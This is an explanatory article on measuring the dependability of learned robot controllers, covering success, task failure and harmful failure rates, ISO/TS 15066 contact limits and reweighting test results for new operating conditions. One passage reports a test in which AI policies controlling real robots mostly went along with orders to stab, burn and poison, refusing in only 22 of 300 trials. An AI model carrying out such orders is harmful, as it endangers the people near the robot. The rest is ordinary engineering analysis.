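# Dependable Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Robot Tasks: Predicting Performance under New Operating Conditions

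## Background: learned robot control and functional safety

Learned robot control uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers fitted to data, to decide how a robot moves. Functional safety is an older branch of engineering that deals with machines that could injure someone if their control equipment failed, such as presses, trains and chemical plants. Both apply when a company wants to put a learned controller on a robot that works near people, and has to state beforehand how often it will fail and how often a failure will hurt someone. Engineers can measure both rates in tests, but the rates may not hold where the robot is used, because that place differs from the test site.

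### Policies and scenarios

A robot's controller repeatedly takes in sensor readings and outputs the next movement. When a trained network does this job, engineers call the network a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, one common way to train such a network. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the program makes sequences of decisions by trial and error and receives a reward or punishment for each decision, and that training adjusts the program to maximize the total reward. The resulting policy maps what the robot senses to what it does.

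O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a small policy of this kind. A simulated robot had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away while an obstacle slid across its path. Once a second, the policy received four numbers (the positions of the robot and the obstacle, the obstacle's speed, and the goal) and moved the robot 5 inches forward or back. Reaching the goal earned 30 points and a collision cost 50. At the steps in between, the policy gained 5 points for moving towards the goal or lost 5 for moving away, and gained 2 for staying out of the obstacle's path or lost 2 for standing in it. The policy learned when to wait and when to advance through training, without explicit rules. The researchers had set the collision penalty above the goal reward to prioritise safety, but the robot still collided in some tests after training.

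The other common way is to learn from demonstrations. A person operates the robot while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then fits the network to reproduce the recorded action for each reading. The National Academies committee describes a two-phase practice in which people first collect good examples by hand and early controllers then gather more runs to cover more situations. Most large camera-driven manipulation policies start from demonstrations. Learning from demonstrations avoids having to balance rewards, but the recordings don't show what to do in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

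A scenario is one complete set of environment conditions and goals for a single run of the policy. In the simulation above, three numbers define a scenario: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its starting time (0 to 10 seconds) and the distance to the goal (0 to 50 inches). A run lasts up to 100 seconds, so one scenario can contain 100 decisions. A scenario can also include facts that the policy never receives. Here, the obstacle's starting time affects the outcome but is not one of the policy's four inputs.

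### Testing conditions and operating conditions

Testers draw their scenarios from one probability distribution, called the testing conditions, while the robot in use meets scenarios from another, called the operating conditions. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a perception network for a self-driving car that engineers train and test in Palo Alto, California, for use in Seattle. Engineers can estimate from weather records how often the car will meet rain in each city, without driving there or labeling any images. So they can sometimes know a good deal about the operating conditions before the network has run in them.

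Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a policy and those in which it operates. It can change a policy's score even when the network stays the same, because the score depends on the mix of conditions in which it is measured. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of dry scenarios and 80% of rainy ones. It scores 97.1% overall if one scenario in ten is rainy, but 89.5% if half are.

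The shift is harder to characterize in camera images. O'Brien (2022) separates an image's label (its main subject) from its context (everything else, such as the time of day) in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper. Correcting for a change in the mix of labels is routine, but correcting for a change of context is not, because usually nobody knows which parts of the context affect the network. Ordinary testing does little to reveal them because test images tend to come from the same collection as the training images. Conditions that are rare in the training images are therefore also rare in the test images, and an accidental correlation the network learned in training will probably hold in the test too.

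Most research on distribution shift tries to train networks that suffer less from it. Domain adaptation adjusts a network to a new setting using data from that setting. Invariant risk minimisation gives every training environment equal weight, regardless of how many examples it supplied, and group distributionally robust optimisation trains the network to reduce its error on the worst-performing group of examples. O'Brien wrote in 2022 that none of the many methods for generalising to new domains had consistently beaten simply training a network to minimise its average error. The National Academies committee says that a single network built to withstand every change may become extremely conservative and perform poorly.

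Even if better training makes a policy fail less often, a factory about to install it still needs to know how often it will fail there, with the factory's own lighting and parts. The prediction problem is therefore to take a finished, fixed policy and estimate the rates at which it will succeed, fail harmlessly and cause harm under stated operating conditions.

### Hazards and safety functions

Functional safety describes potential harm in terms of hazard and risk. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". In a microwave oven, the hazard is the radiation inside, which heats flesh just as it heats food. High exposure can cause skin burns and cataracts, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Microwave Ovens*. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, according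 to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. No machine has zero risk. The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use, a level that differs between commercial and military flights, for example.

A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the hazard cannot cause harm. The oven is in a safe state when its radiation source is off. A safety function brings the machine into its safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazardous event occurs. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial drives, cites an IEC standard for this definition. For the oven, the hazardous event is an open door. The FDA requires two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves as soon as someone releases the latch or opens the door, and a monitor that stops the oven if one or both interlocks fail. These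 devices work without any information about the food, so a program that cooks badly would not weaken the protection.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, according to the IEC's (2004) guide to its general standard, IEC 61508. In a microwave oven, it includes the interlocks but not the metal walls, which hold the radiation in without responding to anything. A hazard analysis establishes what a safety function has to do, and a risk assessment establishes how likely it must be to do it when needed. The required likelihood rises as the possible injury gets worse and as people come near the hazard more often. IEC 61508 grades this requirement in safety integrity levels, and the main standard for machinery uses performance levels. According to the guide, safety also can't be judged without considering the whole system and its environment,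 which is the same difficulty that distribution shift creates for a policy.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted", which emphasizes having grounds for the trust. The alternative, the ability to avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", supplies a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable. Dependability in this sense covers availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Reliability means that correct service continues, and safety means that there are no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment, so a machine can be safe but unreliable. Avižienis and colleagues also want a system's specification to state the acceptable frequency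 and severity of failures for "a given use environment". They didn't settle how to measure dependability because they saw no consensus on it. For a learned policy, O'Brien and colleagues later proposed a much narrower quantity, the probability of success without harm in stated conditions.

### Why the usual software checks do not carry over

IEC 61508 and its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, apply to software as well as hardware. O'Brien describes some of the techniques such standards rely on. Engineers write down each required behaviour and link it to the code module responsible for it. They run tests that together exercise every branch of the program, and colleagues read the code to look for mistakes. These techniques all depend on a person being able to find the code that produces a given behaviour.

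An inspector can trace the oven's door requirement from the latch to the circuit that cuts the power, but no single part of a neural network implements a requirement in this way. When a policy has learned to wait for an obstacle, the waiting results from all the fitted numbers together, and reading them would not reveal the scenario in which the robot fails to wait. Complete branch coverage also proves almost nothing, because the code of a small network consists of a few multiplications and additions, and a single input can execute every line. A tester could instead count each unit in the network that switches on or off as a branch, but a large network has far more combinations than anyone could test.

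Learned components also lack a written requirement. According to the National Academies committee, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Anyone can check whether a network fits those examples, but the examples do not specify what it should do with an input unlike all of them. Existing methods have trouble even recognising such inputs.

Verification programs can prove mathematically, for some networks, that no small change to an input will alter the output. The National Academies committee, whose survey runs to the end of 2024, found these methods orders of magnitude short of handling the perception networks then in use. It also noted that the shifts that matter in practice, such as a change of weather, often cannot be described as simple changes to an image. Safety assurance therefore still depends on testing, and on reasoning that extends test results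 from one set of conditions to another.

### From the 2019 paper to the 2022 thesis

The attempt to do this for safety-critical networks, which runs from the 2019 paper to the 2022 thesis, began during Molly O'Brien's internship at exida, a functional-safety firm in Pennsylvania. O'Brien was then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. Her co-authors on the first paper were William Goble of exida, Gregory Hager, her adviser at Johns Hopkins, and Julia Bukowski, an engineer at Villanova University with a background in functional safety. They presented the work at a workshop in New York in February 2020.

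The 2019 paper assumed that the engineer already knows which conditions affect the policy and how often each will occur. A 2022 conference paper, written with Mike Medoff of exida, dropped the first assumption and searched for the conditions that affect a pedestrian detector. Further work, co-authored with Aria Pezeshk of the Food and Drug Administration and others, replaced the list of conditions with the network's internal representation of an image. O'Brien combined this work in a February 2022 thesis and added more experiments with safety functions around networks. The only robot in the thesis was still the simulated arm. The other experiments concern image recognition, including pedestrians and skin cancer, so the thesis gives much less evidence about robot control than about image classification.

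### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies committee studied a similar problem from a public policy perspective. Its central finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures, and that the two communities hardly interact. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion. The National Academies report takes its 97 percent figure from ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and concludes that existing learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

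Taken literally, that is a factor of 30 million, but the two figures have different units. ImageNet accuracy is based on errors per picture, whereas functional-safety standards use dangerous failures per hour or per occasion on which the function has to act. The comparison therefore shows that accuracy is the wrong unit at least as clearly as it shows that accuracy is too low. At ten pictures a second, a 3 percent error rate would mean about a thousand misread pictures an hour, and most of them might do no harm because the next picture corrects them.

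The committee wants engineers to design systems that stay safe even when the learned component errs, for example by adding radar or lidar for cases in which a camera fails. It also asks for a new kind of National Academies benchmark that would divide a task into scenarios, state the severity of the possible harm in each, and require low risk across a range of probability distributions over those scenarios. O'Brien and colleagues had framed the problem similarly in 2019. Few public data sets for safety-critical systems existed when the committee wrote.

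The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, judged in March that the most capable models still could not be trusted to operate unsupervised where failure would cause harm. Its assessment relies on the National Academies report, so it adds little independent evidence about robots. Safety standards have begun to change. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces definitions for classes of artificial-intelligence software. According to the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard will apply directly to the first class, but to the second only with extra requirements from a companion specification. DPS, the Albanian standards directorate, records in *IEC 61508-3 ED3* that the software part entered its formal approval stage on June 1, 2026.

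## Three outcomes: success, task failure and harmful failure

Accuracy puts a robot that stops short of its goal and a robot that hits someone into the same count of failures. A factory may tolerate a stalled robot every day but not an injured worker every year, so O'Brien and colleagues sort failures by their consequences. Every run of a policy in a scenario has one of three outcomes:

| Did the policy complete the task? | Did it cause harm? | Outcome |
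|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Success |
| No | No | Task failure |
| Yes | Yes | Harmful failure |
| No | Yes | Harmful failure |

ML Dependability is the probability of success in a scenario drawn at random from stated operating conditions. Task Undependability is the probability of a task failure, and Harmful Undependability is the probability of a harmful failure. To write these as formulas, let S(x) equal 1 if the policy succeeds in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. Let T(x) and H(x) mark task failures and harmful failures in the same way, and let p(x) be the probability of meeting scenario x in operation. Then, adding over all scenarios:

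- ML Dependability = Σ p(x) · S(x)
- Task Undependability = Σ p(x) · T(x)
- Harmful Undependability = Σ p(x) · H(x)

Each run has exactly one outcome, so S(x) + T(x) + H(x) = 1 for every scenario. The three metrics therefore add up to Σ p(x), which is 1. Where quantities such as speed vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. If ML Dependability falls by two percentage points, the metrics for task failure and harmful failure must together rise by two points, and an engineer can see how much each changed.

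O'Brien and colleagues assume that the policy is fixed and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, and that x includes everything that affects the outcome. A given scenario therefore always ends the same way. If x leaves something out, such as glare on a camera, the robot may succeed in a scenario once and fail in the same scenario later. S(x), T(x) and H(x) then become probabilities between 0 and 1 that still add up to 1.

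### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and the older dependability

Under the testing conditions, ML Dependability is simply accuracy, the fraction of tests that succeed. The two differ once the conditions change, because accuracy describes tests already run, while ML Dependability refers to whatever conditions the engineer specifies. Accuracy also leaves out the consequences of errors. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, describe a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day. At the same 99% accuracy, they say, its 100 mistakes a day could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

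The US standards institute NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability, which is the ability to perform as required without failure "for a given time interval, under given conditions". ML Dependability also specifies conditions, but it has no time interval because it counts scenarios. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "reliability" more narrowly, to cover only failures that affect safety, such as a dangerous misclassification. That is close to Harmful Undependability. The framework derives the required reliability from the larger system, because a network with an independent backup can be allowed more failures than one without.

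Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to faults from outside the system. Machine-learning researchers usually use the word to mean that performance changes little when the inputs change. A policy that collides in a fifth of its runs in every factory would be very robust in this second sense, but too dangerous to install.

The earlier definition of dependability by Avižienis and colleagues includes a judgment about which failures are acceptable, whereas ML Dependability sets no threshold for acceptable performance. They also quote a definition from an existing standard that is closer to ML Dependability: the extent to which a system can be relied on to perform its tasks "exclusively and correctly" under defined conditions. "Exclusively" can be read to include the requirement that the system do no damage while performing those tasks.

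### The simulated robot

O'Brien and colleagues tried the metrics on their simulated robot, which moves 5 inches forward or back in each second of a 100-second run. It starts at 0 inches and cannot go beyond 50. The obstacle crosses from right to left at a constant speed, with its lower edge 25 inches from the robot's base. The robot can reach any goal up to 20 inches away without entering the obstacle's path. To reach farther goals, the robot generally has to go before the obstacle arrives or after it has passed.

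To succeed, the robot must reach or pass the goal at some point and avoid the obstacle for the whole run. It keeps moving after it reaches the goal, and only a collision ends a run early. If the robot reaches the goal and later collides, the run is a harmful failure.

The network is tiny, with two linear layers that multiply their inputs by fitted weights and add up the results. Between the layers, a step replaces negative values with zero. The researchers trained the network by Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each available move. The policy then takes the move with the higher estimate.

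Random noise simulates imperfect sensors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the speed and the starting time and 0.5 for the goal. The starting time is not an input, so its noise presumably reaches the network through the obstacle's position. Because of the noise, a scenario on the edge between success and failure could end differently on a second run, which weakens the assumption that each scenario has one outcome.

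The researchers tested the policy in 100,000 random scenarios, with obstacle speeds drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 inches per second, starting times from 0 to 10 seconds and goals from 0 to 50 inches. The policy succeeded in 90.35% of them, had a task failure in 4.18% and a harmful failure in 5.47%. If the robot did one 100-second run after another, it would collide about twice an hour.

Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower. This was the case in 8% of the scenarios, and the policy failed harmlessly in about half of those. Collisions occurred only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. This was the case in 23% of the scenarios, and the robot collided in nearly a quarter of those. The policy never failed in the remaining 71% of scenarios, where the obstacle was faster and the goal nearer. The overall collision rate of 5.47% is therefore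 too high for a workplace with only near goals and too low for one with only far goals. The researchers used this pattern to choose four new sets of operating conditions.

### Why the collision penalty was not enough

O'Brien and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to timing. The network does not receive the current time, so it did not learn to base decisions on it. It learned to wait until the obstacle had passed and then move as far forward as it could. An obstacle moving at 0.80 inches per second covers at most 80 inches in a run, and a robot that waits for it runs out of time. In these scenarios, the robot had ample time to reach the goal before the obstacle arrived, and a policy that received the current time could perhaps learn to do so.

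The network's lack of a clock explains the collisions less well. When the researchers later gave the same network, still without a clock, a goal nearer than the real one, almost all the collisions disappeared, and in most of those scenarios the robot still reached the real goal. O'Brien and colleagues also describe the collisions as a wrong trade-off between approaching the goal and avoiding the obstacle, which seems the better explanation. Retraining the network with a timing input would have helped separate the two causes, but they did not do this.

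The rewards may explain the trade-off. Although the 50-point penalty for a collision was larger than the 30-point reward for reaching the goal, a policy trained to maximise its expected total can still favour a risky advance. Counting only these two rewards, an advance with a 30% chance of collision and a 70% chance of reaching the goal is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6 points, while staying safe but never reaching the goal is worth 0.

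The smaller rewards favoured progress even more. Before the obstacle had passed, a step towards the goal earned the policy 5 points and each second in the obstacle's path lost it 2, so it gained 3 points overall by advancing into the path and lost 3 by stepping back out. The researchers chose these values so that the immediate reward for progress would outweigh the risk of a large collision penalty later.

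The same reward values may have led the robot to wait too long. It gained 2 points for every second it stayed below an obstacle that had not yet passed, and the forward and backward moves that kept it there cancelled out. Fifteen seconds of waiting earned as many points as reaching the goal, before any discount for later rewards. If the obstacle was slow, the robot could wait for the whole run.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that it is hard to find a reward that teaches this task perfectly, even for a robot with two possible moves, though they do not claim that none exists. A larger collision penalty might have made the robot safer or produced a policy that never approaches a far goal. The separate metrics would at least show such avoidance as a rise in task failures.

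### Hard cases

In the simulation, harm means a collision and nothing else. Real robots raise cases in which the label is less obvious.

If a robot knocks a person's arm aside and then places its part correctly, the definition counts the run as harmful even though the robot completed its task. This is sensible, since completing the task doesn't undo an injury, and it keeps any run from being counted twice. However, Harmful Undependability doesn't measure how often the robot completed its task in the harmful runs.

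A near miss counts as a success if the robot completes its task, so a run in which it passes an inch from someone's face adds as much to ML Dependability as a successful run in an empty room. Nobody is hurt, but a small change in the person's position could have made the run harmful. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, lists near misses among the events that a system should detect, along with anomalies and departures from the conditions it was designed for. A tester can record the smallest distance to a person in each run without changing the three metrics.

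In the simulation, the obstacle cannot hit a robot that stays below its path, so the worst outcome for a robot that waits there is task failure. But a robot that stops while pressing a hot pan against someone's hand causes harm by stopping. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system whose failures only halt it from a fail-safe system, whose failures are all minor. The robot with the hot pan could be the first kind without being the second. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Alexander Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for older robots, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

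A robot can also keep moving after its operator loses control of it. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing that lost its remote connection during a demonstration. It fell on its back and kept jerking until staff pinned it down to switch it off.

Delay can do harm as well. A two-minute delay that is only a task failure when a robot brings a part may be a harmful failure when it brings an inhaler. Avižienis and colleagues classed a service that arrives too late as a timing failure, and Fair Observer's *AI Governance Must Leave the Screen and Enter the Physical World* gives the example of a car that asks its driver to take over too late, so that a software failure becomes a collision. The tester therefore has to decide before the tests how long someone can safely wait, and keep observing for that long. If the run ends at 100 seconds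 and the injury happens at 200, the result will look like a task failure.

The definitions fit worst when the task is itself harmful. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that the group Robocurve published in September. Researchers gave three AI policies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of real two-armed robots and ordered them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The policies explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The other 278 trials did not necessarily end in harm, since a policy can also fail through clumsiness. Under O'Brien's definitions, refusing is a task failure and obeying is a harmful failure. Since neither counts as a success, including such orders in a test lowers ML Dependability even for a policy that always does the right thing. A tester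 could instead define the task in these scenarios as declining the order.

### Contact limits

The simulation would count both a light touch and a crushing grip as collisions. Engineers who install robots near people can already distinguish the two using ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), a safety measure must either prevent collisions or keep them below these limits, so the specification permits some contact.

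The limits are now part of the main standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the editions and finds that ISO 10218-2:2025 includes most of the specification. An annex gives limits for 29 body regions, and the standard now requires the installer to measure forces and pressures during contact. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on its tool, workpiece and program as well as the arm itself. ML Dependability similarly depends on the stated conditions as well as the policy.

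The limits differ for a blow and a squeeze. The force of a blow (transient contact) rises and falls quickly, while the force of a squeeze (quasi-static contact) builds up and stays, as when a robot traps a hand against a table. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 newtons during the first half second after impact and 140 newtons after that. The lower limit for lasting force matters because clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

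An engineer can turn a force limit into a speed limit, by a calculation that *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which absorbs the energy E = F²/2k when the force reaches the limit F. It then assumes the worst case, in which all the energy of the collision goes into the body part. That energy is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other and μ combines their masses (1/μ = 1/m for the person's body part plus 1/m for the robot). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

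v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the force limit is 280 newtons, the body part has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, and the moving part of the robot has a mass of 10 kilograms. The energy limit is then about half a joule and the speed limit about 1.4 metres per second. Halving the force limit halves the speed limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the robot can move faster if the body region is softer, because a softer region can absorb more energy before the force reaches the limit.

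With such limits, a tester can label a run harmful if the force or pressure on any body region exceeded that region's limit. O'Brien's simulation doesn't model forces, so it counts every collision as harmful. This is cautious, but it would overstate the harm done by a slow, padded robot.

The limits are still a convention about pain. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 is meant to keep contact from going beyond the onset of pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* measured these thresholds in volunteers and found that the onset of pain was below the specification's limits and the most pain they could bear was above them. These figures were third quartiles, meaning three quarters of the volunteers had lower thresholds, so most of them would already have felt pain at the official limit.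 But only very few of those who reached the most pain they could bear had minor bruises. A contact slightly over the limit is therefore more likely to hurt than to injure, and the limit seems a reasonable but cautious threshold for harm.

### What a yes-or-no label loses

Any such threshold discards information about severity. With a limit of 140 newtons, a squeeze of 139 newtons can count as a success, while squeezes of 141 and 1,400 newtons each count as one harmful failure. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, but Harmful Undependability measures only the probability, so two policies can both score 1% even if one causes bruises and the other breaks bones.

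A tester who records the forces can easily recover the lost detail about severity. Avižienis and colleagues describe the usual practice of ordering failures by severity and giving each level its own maximum acceptable probability. The tester can divide Harmful Undependability in the same way, for example into 0.9% for pain and bruises and 0.1% for anything worse. If each run is counted only in its most severe class, the classes and the other two metrics still add up to 1. However, the rarer classes need many more tests, and the simple label makes counting and averaging straightforward.

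Contact limits also leave out much of what people fear from a general-purpose robot, such as a burn from spilled coffee or harm from a wrong pill. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public. Rachman and colleagues imagine robots making beds and carrying hot drinks in these settings. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* extends the risks beyond physical injury to informational, economic and social ones, including surveillance. A tester could label a run as harmful because the robot sent a video of someone's bedroom to a stranger, but job losses can't be assigned to any single run, so counting scenarios won't measure them.

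## Predicting performance by reweighting test results

A test campaign produces a list of scenarios and their outcomes. A plain average over the list gives the three metrics for the testing conditions. To predict the metrics for other conditions without running the robot again, O'Brien and colleagues reweight the same outcomes according to how often scenarios of each kind will come up in operation.

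### From scenarios to cells

ML Dependability in operation is the expected value Σ p_O(x) · S(x), where p_O(x) is the probability of scenario x in operation and S(x) is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. We get p_O(x) from knowledge of the workplace and S(x) from testing. If there are D possible scenarios and the policy always produces the same outcome in a given scenario, D runs, one per scenario, determine every S(x). The sum is then exact for any operating conditions.

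Speeds and distances vary continuously, however, so hardly any scenario in use will match a tested one exactly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore divide the space of scenarios into regions, or cells, and group the sum by cell:

ML Dependability = Σ p_O(cell) · S_O(cell)

Here p_O(cell) is the probability that a scenario in operation falls in the cell, and S_O(cell) is the success rate over the scenarios that operation produces there. This sum is still exact, but nobody knows S_O(cell) before the robot is in use. The method puts the success rate from the tests in its place, that is, the number of successful test runs in the cell divided by the number of all test runs in it:

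ML Dependability ≈ Σ p_O(cell) · S_test(cell)

Task Undependability and Harmful Undependability are predicted in the same way, using the measured rates of task failures, T_test(cell), and harmful failures, H_test(cell). The three rates add up to 1 in every cell, so the three predictions also add up to 1.

Apart from sampling error, which depends on the number of runs in each cell, the only approximation is replacing S_O with S_test. This introduces no error in a cell where the policy always succeeds or always fails, or where scenarios are distributed within the cell in the same way during testing and operation.

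### Two cells by hand

Suppose a tester runs a robot 1,000 times, with a near goal in 800 runs and a far goal in 200, and gets these results:

| | Near goal | Far goal | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Success | 776 (97%) | 150 (75%) | 92.6% |
| Task failure | 24 (3%) | 10 (5%) | 3.4% |
| Harmful failure | 0 (0%) | 40 (20%) | 4.0% |

A factory expects near goals in 30% of its runs and far goals in 70%. The predictions for that factory are:

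- ML Dependability = 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 75% = 81.6%
- Task Undependability = 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.4%
- Harmful Undependability = 0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.0%

The harmful rate is three and a half times the rate in the tests, although the policy is the same.

Reweighting removes the effect of the tester's choice of scenario mix on the result. Wiesbrock (2026) shows this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses the opposite mix and reports 86%. If both weight their results by the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about 3 to 4, both get 90.7%.

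### Importance weighting

The same correction is much older than neural networks. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, trace the general method, importance weighting, to a paper that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, and compare it with the adjustments that pollsters make to unrepresentative samples. It multiplies each test result by the ratio of the scenario's probability in operation to its probability in testing, p_test(x). The testing probabilities then cancel:

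Σ p_test(x) · [p_O(x) / p_test(x)] · S(x) = Σ p_O(x) · S(x)

In the two-cell example, each far-goal run gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each near-goal run gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The 40 harmful runs then count as 140 out of 1,000, which is again 14%. Reweighting by cells is therefore importance weighting in which all runs in a cell share one weight.

The method is valid under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits this definition to Shimodaira (2000). Most of the literature on covariate shift uses the weights to train better models, whereas here they only correct a score. According to *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026), an unbiased estimate of performance in the new conditions generally requires such weights,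 but they can make results from a limited sample worse if the ratio varies widely or has no upper limit. In that case, a few runs with very large weights largely determine the estimate.

### The experiment with four operating conditions

O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on their simulated robot. They divided each of the three variables into ten equal parts, which made 1,000 cells, each 1 inch per second by 1 second by 5 inches. The 100,000 test runs averaged 100 per cell. The researchers then defined four new sets of operating conditions. These included Gaussian distributions (bell curves), but the obstacle's starting time stayed uniform from 0 to 10 seconds in all four.

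| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal distance (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 50 |
| Operating 1 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 0 to 30 |
| Operating 2 | Uniform, 0 to 10 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 3 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Uniform, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 4 | Gaussian, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | Gaussian, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

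The first set was meant to be safe, since all collisions in testing had happened with goals at least 38.47 inches away. The second concentrated on those distant goals. The third added slow obstacles, which had caused the task failures. The researchers expected the fourth to be the hardest to predict. They ran 100,000 new simulations under each set to check the predictions. All twelve predictions (three metrics under four sets of conditions) came within 2 percentage points of the observed rates, but they were less accurate for the Gaussian conditions than for the uniform ones.

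Goals from 30 to 50 inches made up 40% of the tests but accounted for every collision, so the predicted collision rate for the second set is 5.47% / 0.4, or 13.7%. Carrying over the test result of 5.47% would have given a rate 8 points too low for the second set. For the first set, it would have given 5.47%, while the cell-based prediction is zero.

Two percentage points is still a wide margin when predicting harm. If a policy had a predicted collision rate of zero but collided in 2% of its 100-second runs, the prediction would count as accurate, yet the robot would hit something about once every 83 minutes of continuous operation.

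The first two sets were also easy to predict, so only the Gaussian sets test the approximation. The limits of the first two sets, 30 and 50 inches, coincide with cell edges, and the scenarios are spread evenly inside each cell, as they were in testing. Replacing S_O with S_test therefore causes no error for these sets, and only chance differences remain.

### Why the Gaussian predictions were worse

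A hypothetical calculation shows how the error arises. It assumes that every run with a distant goal and an obstacle moving at 0.80 inches per second or slower ends in a task failure. Test speeds were uniform, so in the cells that cover speeds from 0 to 1 inch per second, 80% of the test runs were at or below 0.80 and would have failed.

Under the third set of conditions, 15.9% of runs have speeds in these cells, so the predicted rate of task failures is 0.80 × 15.9% = 12.7%. But 13.6% of runs have a speed of 0.80 or less, so the prediction is 0.9 points too low. This is because the average over the cell came from evenly spread speeds, while the speeds in operation are concentrated towards the slow end.

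Most of the crowding comes from how the researchers handled impossible values. A Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 yields a negative speed 6.7% of the time, and they set these speeds to 0. So 42% of the operating runs in these cells have an obstacle that never moves, which almost never happens under uniform sampling. In the fourth set, the same rule puts another 6.7% of the goals at exactly 50 inches, the far limit of the robot's reach.

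Smaller cells would help. If a boundary lay at 0.80, each cell would contain only failures or only other outcomes, and the error in this illustration would disappear. O'Brien and colleagues also expect smaller cells to give better predictions. But halving the cell width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells, which reduces the average number of test runs per cell from 100 to about 12.

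Giving every run its own weight would avoid cells, but the estimate would then leave out stationary obstacles. They make up 6.7% of operation, and no test run had an obstacle speed of exactly 0. With cells, the estimate can at least use the results for slow obstacles in their place.

Wiesbrock proposes to stop dividing once the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a cell. He concedes that hardly anyone can reach that point systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible. For image classifiers, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses a stricter criterion, with cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. A simple two-dimensional example already needed 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

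### What the experiment took for granted

The confirming runs used the same simulator as the tests, and the researchers drew the operating scenarios themselves, so they knew the operating probabilities. They also had test runs in every cell. The three variables described everything that mattered apart from the sensor noise, and a scenario worked the same way in simulated operation as in testing. The experiment shows that the arithmetic works under these conditions, but any of them can fail to hold in a real installation.

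### A wrong forecast of use

Suppose the factory in the two-cell example changes its product, and far goals make up 90% of its runs instead of 70%. Harmful failures then rise from 14% to 18%, although every test result remains correct.

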